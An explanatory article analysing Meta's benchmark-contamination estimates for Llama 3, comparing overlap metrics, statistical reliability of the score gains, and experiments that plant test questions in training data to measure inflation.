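# Benchmark contamination in Llama 3: text overlap and score gains

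## What Meta measured in Llama 3, and what it found

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Companies that build language models publish their models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, and other people use those scores to compare models. The comparison assumes that the models were not trained on the questions. This is hard to guarantee because a language model first learns from a pre-training corpus, an enormous collection of text taken largely from the web, which can include test questions and sometimes their answers. Contamination is the presence of benchmark material in a model's training data. A high score on a contaminated benchmark could mean that the model can do the task or that it has memorized the answers, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

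*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways test material gets into a training corpus. Benchmark authors post their questions on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawlers pick them up. Many benchmarks also draw on text that was already public, such as the Wikipedia articles used in SQuAD, a reading test. When outside researchers test a model over the internet, its developer may store their questions and train a later model on them.

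Llama 3 is a family of language models that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. It comes in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, named for how many billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each has. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the Llama Team's paper on the models, includes a short contamination analysis that estimates how much of each benchmark overlapped with the training text and how much that overlap raised the scores.

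The corpus held about 15 trillion tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads. Meta removed duplicate pages, near-duplicate documents, and lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This reduces the number of copies of a test question but can leave one behind. Meta reports that it used no training sets from common benchmarks during annealing, a late phase of pre-training on a small amount of high-quality text. Training sets are the practice questions that many benchmarks publish alongside the test, so excluding them from annealing does not keep test questions out of the rest of the corpus.

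### How the estimate works

Readers of a benchmark score care whether matching text in the training corpus helped the model, but a program can only search for the text itself. Meta's procedure starts from the matches and uses the models' own scores to decide how much matching should count as contamination. It largely follows *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Meta researchers that compared several ways of measuring overlap.

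For each test question, Meta searched the corpus for matching 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens. An 8-gram matches if it occurs at least once anywhere in the corpus, so a question's matches can come from unrelated documents. The question's contamination score is the fraction of its tokens that lie inside a match, from 0 for no match to 1 when matches cover the whole question. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same count with runs of three, treating each word as a token. Their sentence is "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics", and their imaginary corpus contains "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how". A word that lies in two matches counts once, so seven of the twelve words count and the score is 7/12, or 0.58.

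The next step is to choose a threshold, the contamination score above which a question counts as contaminated. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the sentence above, but 0.6 would not. The flagged share is the percentage of questions above the threshold, and the clean subset is the questions that remain. Any threshold will misclassify some questions. A false positive is a flagged question whose match didn't help the model, perhaps because the matching words were a stock phrase. A false negative is an unflagged question that the model did have help with, for instance from a paraphrase.

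The estimated performance gain is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean subset, in percentage points. Readers can easily mistake it for the flagged score minus the clean score, which is larger. On PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the 405B model scored 85.6% overall and Meta's estimated gain is 8.1 points, so the model scored 77.5% on the clean questions. Singh and colleagues prefer this definition because it accounts for how many questions are contaminated. If only two are, even a huge difference between the model's scores on those two and on the rest barely changes the overall score.

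Meta chose a separate threshold for flagging questions on each benchmark, taking the value with the "maximal significant estimated performance gain across the three model sizes". The reasoning comes from Singh and colleagues, who argue that a good measure of contamination picks out the questions on which the model had an undue advantage, so the best threshold is the one at which the scores separate most. Because the three models share a threshold on each benchmark, Meta's table gives one flagged share per benchmark and three gains. The flagged share depends on how the models scored as well as on how much text matched.

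The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, particularly when few clean questions remain. Singh and colleagues guard against this by dividing each gain by its standard error, which measures chance variation and grows as the clean subset shrinks. They then maximise this ratio separately for each model. Meta required statistical significance but then took the largest gain. It does not say exactly how it combined the three model sizes or report the thresholds, which Singh and colleagues recommend publishing.

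### The results

The table below lists all of Meta's figures, ordered by flagged share. Gains are in percentage points, and a dash means Meta gave no estimate.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Flagged share (%) | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | Questions in a running dialogue about a passage | 99 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| AGIEval | Questions from exams written for people, such as college entrance tests | 98 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
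| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 96 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks on which earlier models fell short of people | 95 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | Which of four endings continues a short text | 85 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| WorldSense | Artificially generated puzzles about simple scenes | 73 | -3.1 | -0.4 | 3.9 |
| SiQA | Reasoning about social situations | 63 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
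| PiQA | Which of two methods achieves a physical goal | 55 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions that people typed into Google | 52 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | 41 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| CommonSenseQA | Multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge | 30 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science, multiple choice | 21 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
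| Winogrande | Which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence | 6 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.2 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1 | 0.0 | -0.1 | -0.2 |
| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia passages | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic | – | – | – | – |
| HumanEval | Completing a Python function from its description | – | – | – | – |
| MBPP | Short Python programming problems | – | – | – | – |
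| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects | – | – | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder MMLU with up to ten options | – | – | – | – |
| RACE | Reading comprehension from school English exams | – | – | – | – |

In its text, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives HellaSwag and PiQA as examples of high overlap with a high gain, and Natural Questions as an example of high overlap with almost no gain. Other benchmarks also show gains. The largest estimated gains are on BIG-Bench Hard, at 26 to 41 points, and the estimate for AGIEval reaches 19.9 points. QuAC, BoolQ, OpenBookQA and SiQA show smaller gains at all three model sizes.

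The share of a benchmark flagged as contaminated doesn't reliably predict the estimated gain. BoolQ and BIG-Bench Hard have nearly the same share, 96% and 95%, but the 405B model's gains on them are 3.9 and 41.0 points. SiQA has a higher share than PiQA but about a third of the gain. More than half of Natural Questions and 41% of GSM8K are flagged, yet the gains are at most 1.6 and 1.3 points. The estimated gain doesn't vary consistently with model size either. It rises with size on BIG-Bench Hard, falls on Natural Questions and hardly changes on HellaSwag.

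The 8B model's estimated gain from GSM8K matches in the ordinary corpus was 0.0, which is odd given another experiment in the same paper. When Meta annealed the 8B model on GSM8K's training questions, its score on the validation questions (held back for checking) rose by 24.0%, while the 405B model barely improved. Since the small model could benefit a good deal from closely related problems, the 0.0 estimate suggests that most of the matches in the ordinary corpus were less useful than worked problems of the same kind.

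The very large gains are less certain than the HellaSwag and PiQA figures because they depend on few clean questions. Meta reports an AGIEval score of 71.6% for the 405B model, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.8 points. The paper's formula for that interval implies that the benchmark has roughly 2,400 questions. Since 98% of them are flagged, only about 50 are clean. A score on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is nearly as large as the estimated gain of 16.3 points.

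Singh and colleagues put BIG-Bench Hard at around 5,000 questions, which would leave about 250 clean ones, too many for chance to explain a 41-point gain. But the benchmark mixes 23 very different tasks, and the clean questions may come mostly from the harder ones. The gain is a difference in scores between two groups of questions, and Singh and colleagues describe this sort of analysis as correlational. The calculation doesn't show whether the model did better on one group because the corpus helped or because those questions were easier.

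### Dashes and near-zeros

Meta reports no figures for six benchmarks. It says it left out results that were not significant, for example because the clean or flagged group had too few questions or because the estimate was erratic. It gives no more specific reason for DROP and RACE. For MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval and MBPP, it says 8-gram matching produced such high contamination scores, even at higher thresholds, that it could not get a good estimate of the gain. HumanEval has only 164 problems. If a threshold flagged 95% of them, eight would remain in the clean subset, and one more correct answer would raise the clean score by 12.5 points.

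Those four benchmarks, each marked with a dash, contain a great deal of matching text, and its effect on their scores is unknown. Readers who know Meta's previous paper could easily mistake the dash for a sign that the scores were unaffected, because *Llama 2* (2023) left out of its contamination results the benchmarks that did not appear to have benefited. MMLU and HumanEval are also among the scores that people quote most often when they compare models, so the Llama 3 analysis lacks an estimate where many readers would want one.

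The 1% for MATH and the 0% for SQuAD may understate how much these benchmarks overlap with the corpus. According to Meta, low thresholds flagged many questions in both, but with no gain in score. Because Meta looked for the threshold with the largest gain, it ended up at settings that flag almost nothing, where the gain is close to zero by construction. Meta suggests that either contamination does not help on these benchmarks or matching runs longer than eight tokens would give a better estimate. The paper does not explain how rows with gains at or below zero met a rule that requires a significant gain.

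### How flagged share and gain fit together

A little algebra connects the two figures. Let p be the flagged share written as a fraction, F the model's score on the flagged questions and C its score on the clean ones. If every question counts equally, the whole-benchmark score is

whole = p × F + (1 − p) × C

and subtracting C from both sides gives

gain = p × (F − C).

The estimated gain is the flagged share multiplied by the difference in score between flagged and clean questions, F − C. This is exact when the benchmark score is a plain average over questions. It would not hold exactly for MMLU, where Meta averages over subjects. Dividing Meta's gain by its flagged share gives F − C. The last column of the next table lists this difference for the 405B model, which Meta did not publish and which is calculated here from its rounded figures.

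| Benchmark | Flagged share (%) | Meta's estimated gain | Flagged minus clean (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| HellaSwag | 85 | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| AGIEval | 98 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| PiQA | 55 | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 21 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| QuAC | 99 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| WorldSense | 73 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| SiQA | 63 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| BoolQ | 96 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 41 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
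| CommonSenseQA | 30 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Natural Questions | 52 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

MATH, SQuAD and Winogrande are missing because dividing one tiny rounded number by another gives nothing useful.

OpenBookQA's rank changes most when benchmarks are compared by the difference between flagged and clean questions instead of by gain. Its gain of 2.6 points, the same as SiQA's, looks minor in Meta's table. But the 405B model scored 12.4 points higher on OpenBookQA's flagged questions than on its clean ones, close to the difference for PiQA. The effect on the published score is small only because Meta flagged about a fifth of the questions. Because OpenBookQA has only about 500 questions, about 105 of them flagged, the 12.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That margin doesn't account for Meta having searched for the threshold with the largest gain.

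Contamination appears to have had little effect on the Natural Questions score. The estimated gain is small, and the model did only 1.5 points better on flagged questions than on clean ones, so a small share of flagged questions does not explain the small gain.

The formula also limits the gain: because F − C cannot exceed 100 points, the gain in points cannot exceed the percentage of questions flagged. A benchmark with 1% flagged could not have shown a gain above one point even if the model had answered every flagged question correctly and every clean one wrongly. When 98 or 99% is flagged, the gain nearly equals F − C and depends heavily on the model's score on a handful of clean questions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that when a method flags almost all of a benchmark, comparing scores cannot separate true positives from false ones.

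### How many developers publish such figures

Meta was one of the few developers to publish information of this kind. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, counting results released before September 2024, and found adequate information on overlap for nine. Four of these had open training data that anyone could check. The other five were GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (the version that Meta's table covers), Qwen2, Palmyra and Apple Intelligence, whose developers had published overlap statistics and a method. Alibaba, Writer and Apple, which made the last three, supplied some of the information only after the researchers asked. The survey did not assess the quality of the methods, so its standard for adequate information was low.

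Meta does not appear to have published a comparable table for its later models. When rumours spread in 2025 that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, called the claim "simply not true", as ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported. He was denying deliberate training on the tests, which leaves open how much test material the training data contained by accident. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), on a newer model family, lists no contamination section in its table of contents, although its benchmark methodology could still mention the subject.

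## Text overlap: why the flagged share and the score gain come apart

Finding eight tokens of a test question in a corpus doesn't show that they came from a copy of the question, or that the model learned anything useful from them. To see how much this matters, Singh and colleagues scored the same questions for text overlap in four ways and checked which scores best picked out the questions on which models did unusually well. They used 13 benchmarks and seven models: four sizes of Llama 1, the first generation of Llama models, and three of Pythia, a family of smaller research models. They had access to both families' training corpora, so they could search for matches directly.

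### Four ways to score the same overlap

All four metrics start from runs of at least eight tokens that a question shares with the corpus, but they count these matches differently. If a 60-token question has three separate 8-token matches, the matches cover 24 tokens, so the share of tokens, which is the metric Meta used for Llama 3, is 24/60. The question contains 53 overlapping 8-grams, of which three match, so the share of 8-grams is 3/53. The longest-match metric counts only the longest match and gives 8/60.

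Now suppose that the same question has one unbroken match of 24 tokens. That run contains 17 8-grams, and the scores change as follows.

| Metric | Three separate 8-token matches | One unbroken 24-token match |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share of 8-grams | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Share of tokens, with small differences allowed | 0.40 or more | 0.40 or more |
| Longest match | 0.13 | 0.40 |

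Three short matches totaling 24 tokens make up the same share of a question as a single run of 24 tokens. But the single run is much more likely to come from a copy of the question, since three short matches can easily come from three unrelated web pages.

The third metric in the table is close to the one Meta used for Llama 2. It lets a match continue past a few differing tokens, which should help detect lightly edited copies. But when Singh and colleagues allowed five differing tokens instead of none, the ranking of questions from least to most contaminated barely changed.

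### Large shares with no gain

On SiQA and on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, up to about 50% of the questions had matches, but no model showed a significant gain under any of the four metrics. For Pythia on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH, the loosest threshold flagged up to about 90% of the questions, again with no significant gain. Singh and colleagues treat these matches as false positives, but they concede that the Pythia models may have been too weak to benefit from real contamination, and their method can't distinguish between the two explanations.

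Many false positives are stock phrases, such as "to make every square inch of the" in GSM8K and "is to the left of the red ball" in WorldSense. WorldSense's puzzles are artificially generated, so a few such phrases could recur in a large part of the benchmark. That may be why Meta flagged 73% of it but estimated gains from -3.1 to 3.9 points, although Meta's figures alone can't confirm this.

Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from their own search in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*. A test question asking for the name of the German government that Hitler destroyed matched a biography of the American pilot James Doolittle because both contained "in the 1920s and early 1930s".

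Question length also affects the score. One 8-token match gives a score of 0.8 in a 10-token question but 0.05 in a 160-token question. Natural Questions has short queries, so common wording can cover most of a query even if the corpus contains no copy of the benchmark. This plausibly explains its 52% flagged share and tiny gain in Llama 3, though that is again an inference. The older models showed the same pattern, with a significant gain on Natural Questions for only two of the seven when overlap was measured as a share of tokens.

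Passages in reading tests often come from Wikipedia or other public pages, so a corpus can contain a passage without containing any of the questions later written about it. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-3 in 2020. It flagged any question that shared a single run of 8 to 13 words with the corpus, and so counted more than 90% of QuAC, SQuAD and DROP as contaminated. Meta's shares of 99% for QuAC and 96% for BoolQ may have a similar cause. The model is given the passage during the test anyway, so having seen it before helps much less than having seen the answer.

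A match can also contain a question without its answer. Li (2023) counted these matches separately in *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Llama Series Models*. Li searched the web for each question together with its correct answer, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of Llama 1's training text. Of the 1,213 MMLU questions that matched, 355 appeared without the answer.

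The largest Llama 2 model scored 67.6% on clean MMLU questions and 66.7% on all matching ones, so overlap appears to have no effect when all matches are counted together. It scored 70.9% on questions whose answers also matched, but I would not draw strong conclusions from that difference.

Li's percentages are consistent with groups of only 123 and 86 questions, which suggests that Li tested only a sample of the matches. In groups that small, a gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

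A model can learn a fact from matching text that isn't a copy of the test. Udandarao and colleagues found a dictionary entry for "vitreous" that matched a trivia question about the substance between the eye's lens and retina. The entry contains the answer, but few people would consider it cheating for a model to learn such a fact from a dictionary.

### Gains that Meta's metric can miss

Singh and colleagues found no significant gain on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP for any of the seven models when they measured contamination by the share of matching tokens. When they used the longest match instead, they found gains on GSM8K and MBPP for all four Llama 1 models, and on MATH for three of them. On MMLU, they found a significant gain for all seven models using the longest match, compared with three using the share of tokens.

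The 60-token example suggests why. Scattered stock phrases can give an ordinary question the same share of matched tokens as a partly copied one. Any threshold then puts both in the same group, which shrinks the difference in scores between the groups. Ranking questions by their longest match places the copied one higher.

A short text match can still indicate contamination. A GSM8K problem about assembling toys mentions "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", and the Llama 1 corpus contains a text with 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The problem's longest-match score is only 0.115. Of the four Llama 1 models, only the two larger ones solved it. Singh and colleagues think the match is unlikely to be a false positive, but they caution that one question isn't conclusive evidence.

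For Llama 3, Meta reported gains of 0.0 to 1.3 points on GSM8K and about zero on MATH, and gave no estimate for MBPP, MMLU or HumanEval. The longest-match metric worked best on these five benchmarks for the older models, so Meta's zeros and missing estimates there may be false negatives. On MMLU and HumanEval, Meta's overlap scores were too high to leave a usable clean subset. The longest-match metric might have made an estimate possible, because it doesn't add up scattered matches. Nobody appears to have published longest-match figures for Llama 3. The recommendation to use that metric came out in November 2024, four months after the Llama 3 paper.

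For the largest Llama 1 model, 65B, the estimated gains were about 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PiQA. Developers had usually reported much smaller gains. Meta's estimates for the largest Llama 2 model on HellaSwag and parts of MMLU ranged from about 1 to 3 points. The models and corpora differ, but Singh and colleagues attribute the low figures in earlier reports mostly to poor choices of metric and threshold.

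The share of questions flagged depends partly on the minimum length of a match. On PiQA, 67.9% of the questions had a match of eight tokens, but only 33.8% had one of ten. The 65B model did better on many of the questions that dropped out, so the longer minimum created false negatives. Requiring a match to occur more than once in the corpus had a similar effect. Meta's settings for Llama 3, eight tokens and a single occurrence, were the most sensitive that Singh and colleagues tried.

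Developers still use longer matches, and match length can determine whether an effect is significant. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model using a procedure adapted from Llama 2. With 13-token matches, it found a significant effect on DROP: the model scored 82.3% overall, 81.1% on questions with little overlap and 85.5% on questions with at least 80% overlap. With 20-token matches, the effect was no longer significant, although the model, corpus and questions were the same. The procedure is also strict, because it counts an effect only if four overlapping groups of questions all differ significantly from the average.

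### Fragments and whole questions

A much stricter search gives some idea of how many of Meta's matches are copies of whole questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues built a tool that finds exact strings in very large text collections (*INFINI-GRAM MINI*, 2025). They split each question or passage into overlapping strings of 50 characters and flagged it if at least 80% of them occurred in the collection. The table compares their results for DCLM-baseline, a public collection of filtered web text, with Meta's figures for Llama 3.

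| Benchmark | Flagged by Meta, 8-token matches (%) | Flagged in DCLM-baseline, 50-character strings (%) | Meta's estimated gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 98 | 3.1 | 16.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95 | 0.1 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| SiQA | 63 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | 41 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 21 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| SQuAD | 0 | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | – | 27.7 | – |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the corpora differ, but a fall from 95% to 0.1% is hard to explain by the choice of corpus alone. It suggests that most of Meta's matches on BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval and HellaSwag are fragments. SQuAD shows the opposite pattern because Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest gain, and on SQuAD that threshold flagged almost nothing.

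When a strict search flags a question, the corpus usually contains the answer too. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the flagged questions from DCLM-baseline. In 82.6% of cases, the corpus contained both the question and the answer as they appear in the benchmark, and only 1% were unrelated text. But a strict search can miss copies with small changes in wording or even capitalization. Li, who allowed for small changes, found 775 HellaSwag questions together with their correct endings in Common Crawl, about 8% of those tested.

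Even 8% seems too little to explain a 14-point gain on HellaSwag, because by the formula for the gain, useful matches for only 8% of questions could add at most 8 points. Another possible explanation is the way researchers score the test. On HellaSwag and PiQA, Singh and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each possible answer and took the most probable one as its choice. One HellaSwag question describes a man who sits on some rocks with a pocket knife, and the correct ending has him take "a small stone from the flowing river". If that phrase occurs on any page in the corpus, the model may assign the correct ending a higher probability, even if the corpus doesn't contain the question.

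Singh and colleagues' evidence for this is preliminary. Contamination scores based only on matches in the correct answer separated the questions better than scores based on matches anywhere. The longest match also did slightly worse than the other metrics on these two benchmarks, as expected if several short, unrelated matches each helped a little. They question whether such matches should count as contamination or instead show a weakness in this way of scoring answers.

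Their search also included the correct answer to each question but not the wrong ones. A correct answer made of common phrases would therefore get a high contamination score, and any model might also assign it a higher probability, whatever pages it had trained on. If Meta searched and scored in the same way, part of its estimated gains on HellaSwag and PiQA may come from common wording rather than memorized questions.

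### How far to trust an estimated gain

Before asking what caused a gain, it is worth checking whether chance could have produced it. Singh and colleagues do this with a z-score:

z = gain / (σ / √N)

Here N is the number of questions in the clean subset and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the whole benchmark. For questions scored as either right or wrong, σ is at most 50 points. A z-score above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance in a single test.

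The gain on HellaSwag has much stronger statistical support than the gain on AGIEval, though the two look equally solid in Meta's table. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, and Meta flags 85% of them as contaminated, which leaves about 1,500 clean ones. The standard error is then 50/√1,500, or 1.3 points, so the gain of 14.3 points has a z-score near 11. AGIEval has roughly 40 clean questions, so its standard error is about 7.9 points, and its slightly larger gain of 16.3 points has a z-score near 2.

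The cutoff of 2 is also valid only if the researchers chose the threshold in advance. Picking the threshold that gives the largest gain biases the estimate upward. This bias matters little for HellaSwag but could account for much of a gain measured on 40 questions. Picking the threshold with the largest z-score instead reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

A high z-score rules out chance, but the flagged questions may still be easier than the rest, which is a concern for the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Suppose that a model scores 88% on the easier tasks and 45% on the harder ones, with no help from contamination. If the flagged 95% of questions all came from the easier tasks and the rest from the harder ones, the estimated gain would be 0.95 × 43, or 41 points, the same figure Meta reported for the 405B model. The real split is surely less extreme, but calculating the gain within each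 task would show how much of it remains once differences between tasks are removed.

For Llama 1, the best threshold for BIG-Bench Hard was a longest-match score of only about 0.05, so a single 8-token match was enough to flag a question of up to about 160 tokens. A threshold that low may sort questions by type more than by whether the model had seen them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the metric with the largest gain can favor one that flags easy questions. They think such a metric is unlikely to work across many benchmarks, which gives some reassurance about the longest-match metric but less about any single row of a table.

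Recent developers handle these problems unevenly. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave rare wording more weight than common phrases and counted overlap with the answer as well as the question. They also searched part of the training data for reworded questions, which n-grams miss. When they removed the contaminated questions, their model's score fell by 1.7 points on GSM8K and rose by 2.3 on MBPP. Contamination is unlikely to have lowered the MBPP score, so the rise gives a rough idea of how much chance and differences in question difficulty can change scores. They did not report flagged shares or significance tests, so the small differences are hard to interpret.

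Udandarao and colleagues tested more directly whether chance could explain the score changes. They removed the flagged questions from three spoken question-answering benchmarks, then compared each new score with the scores from 100 random removals of the same number of questions. Across four models, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant at the 1% level. Some of the others could hardly have shown an effect, because on one benchmark they had flagged only four of 1,000 questions, and removing them can't change the score by even half a point.

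The significant result came from a benchmark of 300 questions, 23 of them flagged, where removing the flagged questions lowered one model's score by 2.3 points more than random removal did. Random removal doesn't control for difficulty, so the flagged questions might just have been easier. Two other models that had also trained on the dataset containing most of the matches lost 1.6 and 2.1 points more than under random removal. The fourth model had trained without that dataset, and its score rose slightly when the same 23 questions were removed. If those questions were simply easier, its score should have fallen too. With so few questions, this evidence is only suggestive. Singh and colleagues note that a direct test would require retraining a model without the matching text, which is expensive for large models.

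## Training experiments that plant test questions in the data

Researchers can plant test questions in the training data of smaller models and measure how much the scores rise, instead of retraining a large model without the matching text. They then know exactly which questions the model was trained on. If they also pick those questions at random, the planted and unplanted ones are equally hard on average, so any difference in score beyond chance is an effect of the planted text. Meta's flagged and clean questions, by contrast, may not be equally hard.

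### Copies, model size and fresh text

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text. They planted questions from seven benchmarks in the text: HellaSwag, PiQA, SiQA, BoolQ, MMLU, Winogrande and ARC-Easy. Each planted question appeared between 4 and 144 times with its correct answer, at random places in the corpus. They left another 10,000 questions out of the corpus.

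The experiment first required removing near-duplicate questions, because all seven benchmarks contain questions that give away the answers to other questions. The filtering seems to have worked, since a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on the held-out questions and a clean one scored 41.9%.

The size of the effect depends on how much other text is in the training data. A common reference point is compute-optimal training, the balance of model size and data that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives accuracy (%) for models trained at that ratio.

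| Model | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350M | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774M | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6B | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions raised the 774M model's accuracy by about 15 points, and Bordt and colleagues infer that a single copy could add as much as 3. When they held the corpus at 7 billion tokens, the effect of four copies grew from 5 points in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. The effect shrank as the amount of training text increased. Twelve copies gave the 124M model an 18-point advantage at twice the compute-optimal amount of data, but no measurable advantage at 15 times the optimal amount.

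The reason is forgetting, in which the effect of a text fades as the model trains on other things. The researchers planted questions only in one early stretch of the 124M model's training. After the model had trained on one more compute-optimal amount of clean text, every number of copies still raised the score. After five such amounts, even 144 copies had no effect on it. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, the effect leveled off above zero.

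The same fading occurred in OLMo-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. The researchers inserted four copies of every question from HellaSwag, PiQA, Winogrande and ARC-Easy into the training data of a partly trained version, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the increase disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and on PiQA, and no significant gain remained on Winogrande or ARC-Easy. A one-billion-parameter version followed almost the same curve on 5.9 times fewer tokens, and it is also 5.9 times smaller. So a larger model seems to need proportionally more new text to lose the gain.

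Score gains from many copies spread throughout training are harder to eliminate. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven times the compute-optimal amount of data, with the planted questions scattered evenly. Four copies raised the score by about one point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19.

Nobody has planted questions in a model as large as Llama 3 405B, so Bordt and colleagues estimated its forgetting from a setting called weight decay. At every training step, weight decay shrinks all the model's parameters slightly, including whatever earlier steps contributed to them. The share of one step's contribution that survives is

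share left = product of (1 − learning rate × weight decay) over all later steps.

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.999% of what earlier updates contributed to the weights, and after about 460,000 steps only 1% is left. The 124M model forgot faster than this calculation predicts at all four weight-decay settings tested. If that holds for large models too, the calculation gives a minimum amount of forgetting. By this estimate, OLMo-7B has likely forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

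This estimate is a heuristic, because the researchers had to assume a value for Llama 3's weight decay and because early data can still affect later training steps after its direct contribution has vanished. It is also not evidence that the 405B model had completely forgotten the other 90%.

*The Contamination Paradox* (2025) offers an explanation for why leaked questions matter so much in some models and hardly at all in others. It proposes that how much of a test a model memorizes depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and on how much memorizing the test would reduce its training error. That reduction depends on the dose, the share of the training tokens that come from the benchmark. One copy each of 10,000 questions is about half a million tokens, or 0.003% of the 774M model's compute-optimal corpus. Llama 3's corpus is roughly 1,000 times larger, so the same dose would take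 about 1,000 copies of each question. But Llama 3 405B also has over 500 times as many parameters, and the number of copies alone doesn't show whether its greater capacity would outweigh a smaller dose.

### Questions without answers, and when the model sees them

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of planting only part of a test item. They chose translation, where each item separates easily into a source sentence and its reference translation. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, after removing the roughly 10% of test examples that were already in the data. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches the reference, from 0 to 100.

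Planting the source and translation together inflated scores by up to 30 BLEU points in the 8B model and about 9 in the 1B model. Planting only the source, or only the translation, had small and inconsistent effects. These small effects fit Meta's small gains on BoolQ, where most matches may come from passages alone, though translation is a different task. The inflation was mostly limited to the planted test, and scores on a new test from the following year rose by up to 26 points less.

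A model also needs some relevant knowledge before leaked answers help. For three languages that were almost absent from the training data, even 100 copies of the test data had no measurable effect. Singh and colleagues raised a similar possibility for the Pythia models.

The timing of exposure also matters. When Kocyigit and colleagues planted 100 copies of the test data early in training, the 8B model's German-to-English score rose by about 70 points, but the gain shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Later exposure had a larger final effect, and spreading the copies evenly through training tended to have the largest.

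In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) also found that the effect of early exposure fades, using models with 1 and 8 billion parameters built on Llama 3's architecture. When they planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1B model had not memorized them. Texts planted only in the last quarter were memorized more than texts spread evenly through training, which differs from the translation result. Models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on HellaSwag and PiQA questions that had been planted just once. In models trained on 500 billion tokens, accuracy rose more slowly as the number of copies increased.

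Experiments that use fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small chosen dataset, call for care because the planted questions make up much of the data and come too late for the model to forget them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analyzed versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on test sets. These models scored higher on the original wording than on a reworded version, by a margin about 19 points larger than the clean model's. After a single pass through the test, the margin was only 6 points larger. Versions fine-tuned on the benchmarks' legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage.

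### Long answers and changed wording

Partly remembering a multiple-choice question can be enough for a model to pick the right option, but a competition mathematics problem requires it to write out a whole solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted the 5,000 test problems of MATH, with solutions, in the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, from none to 3,162.

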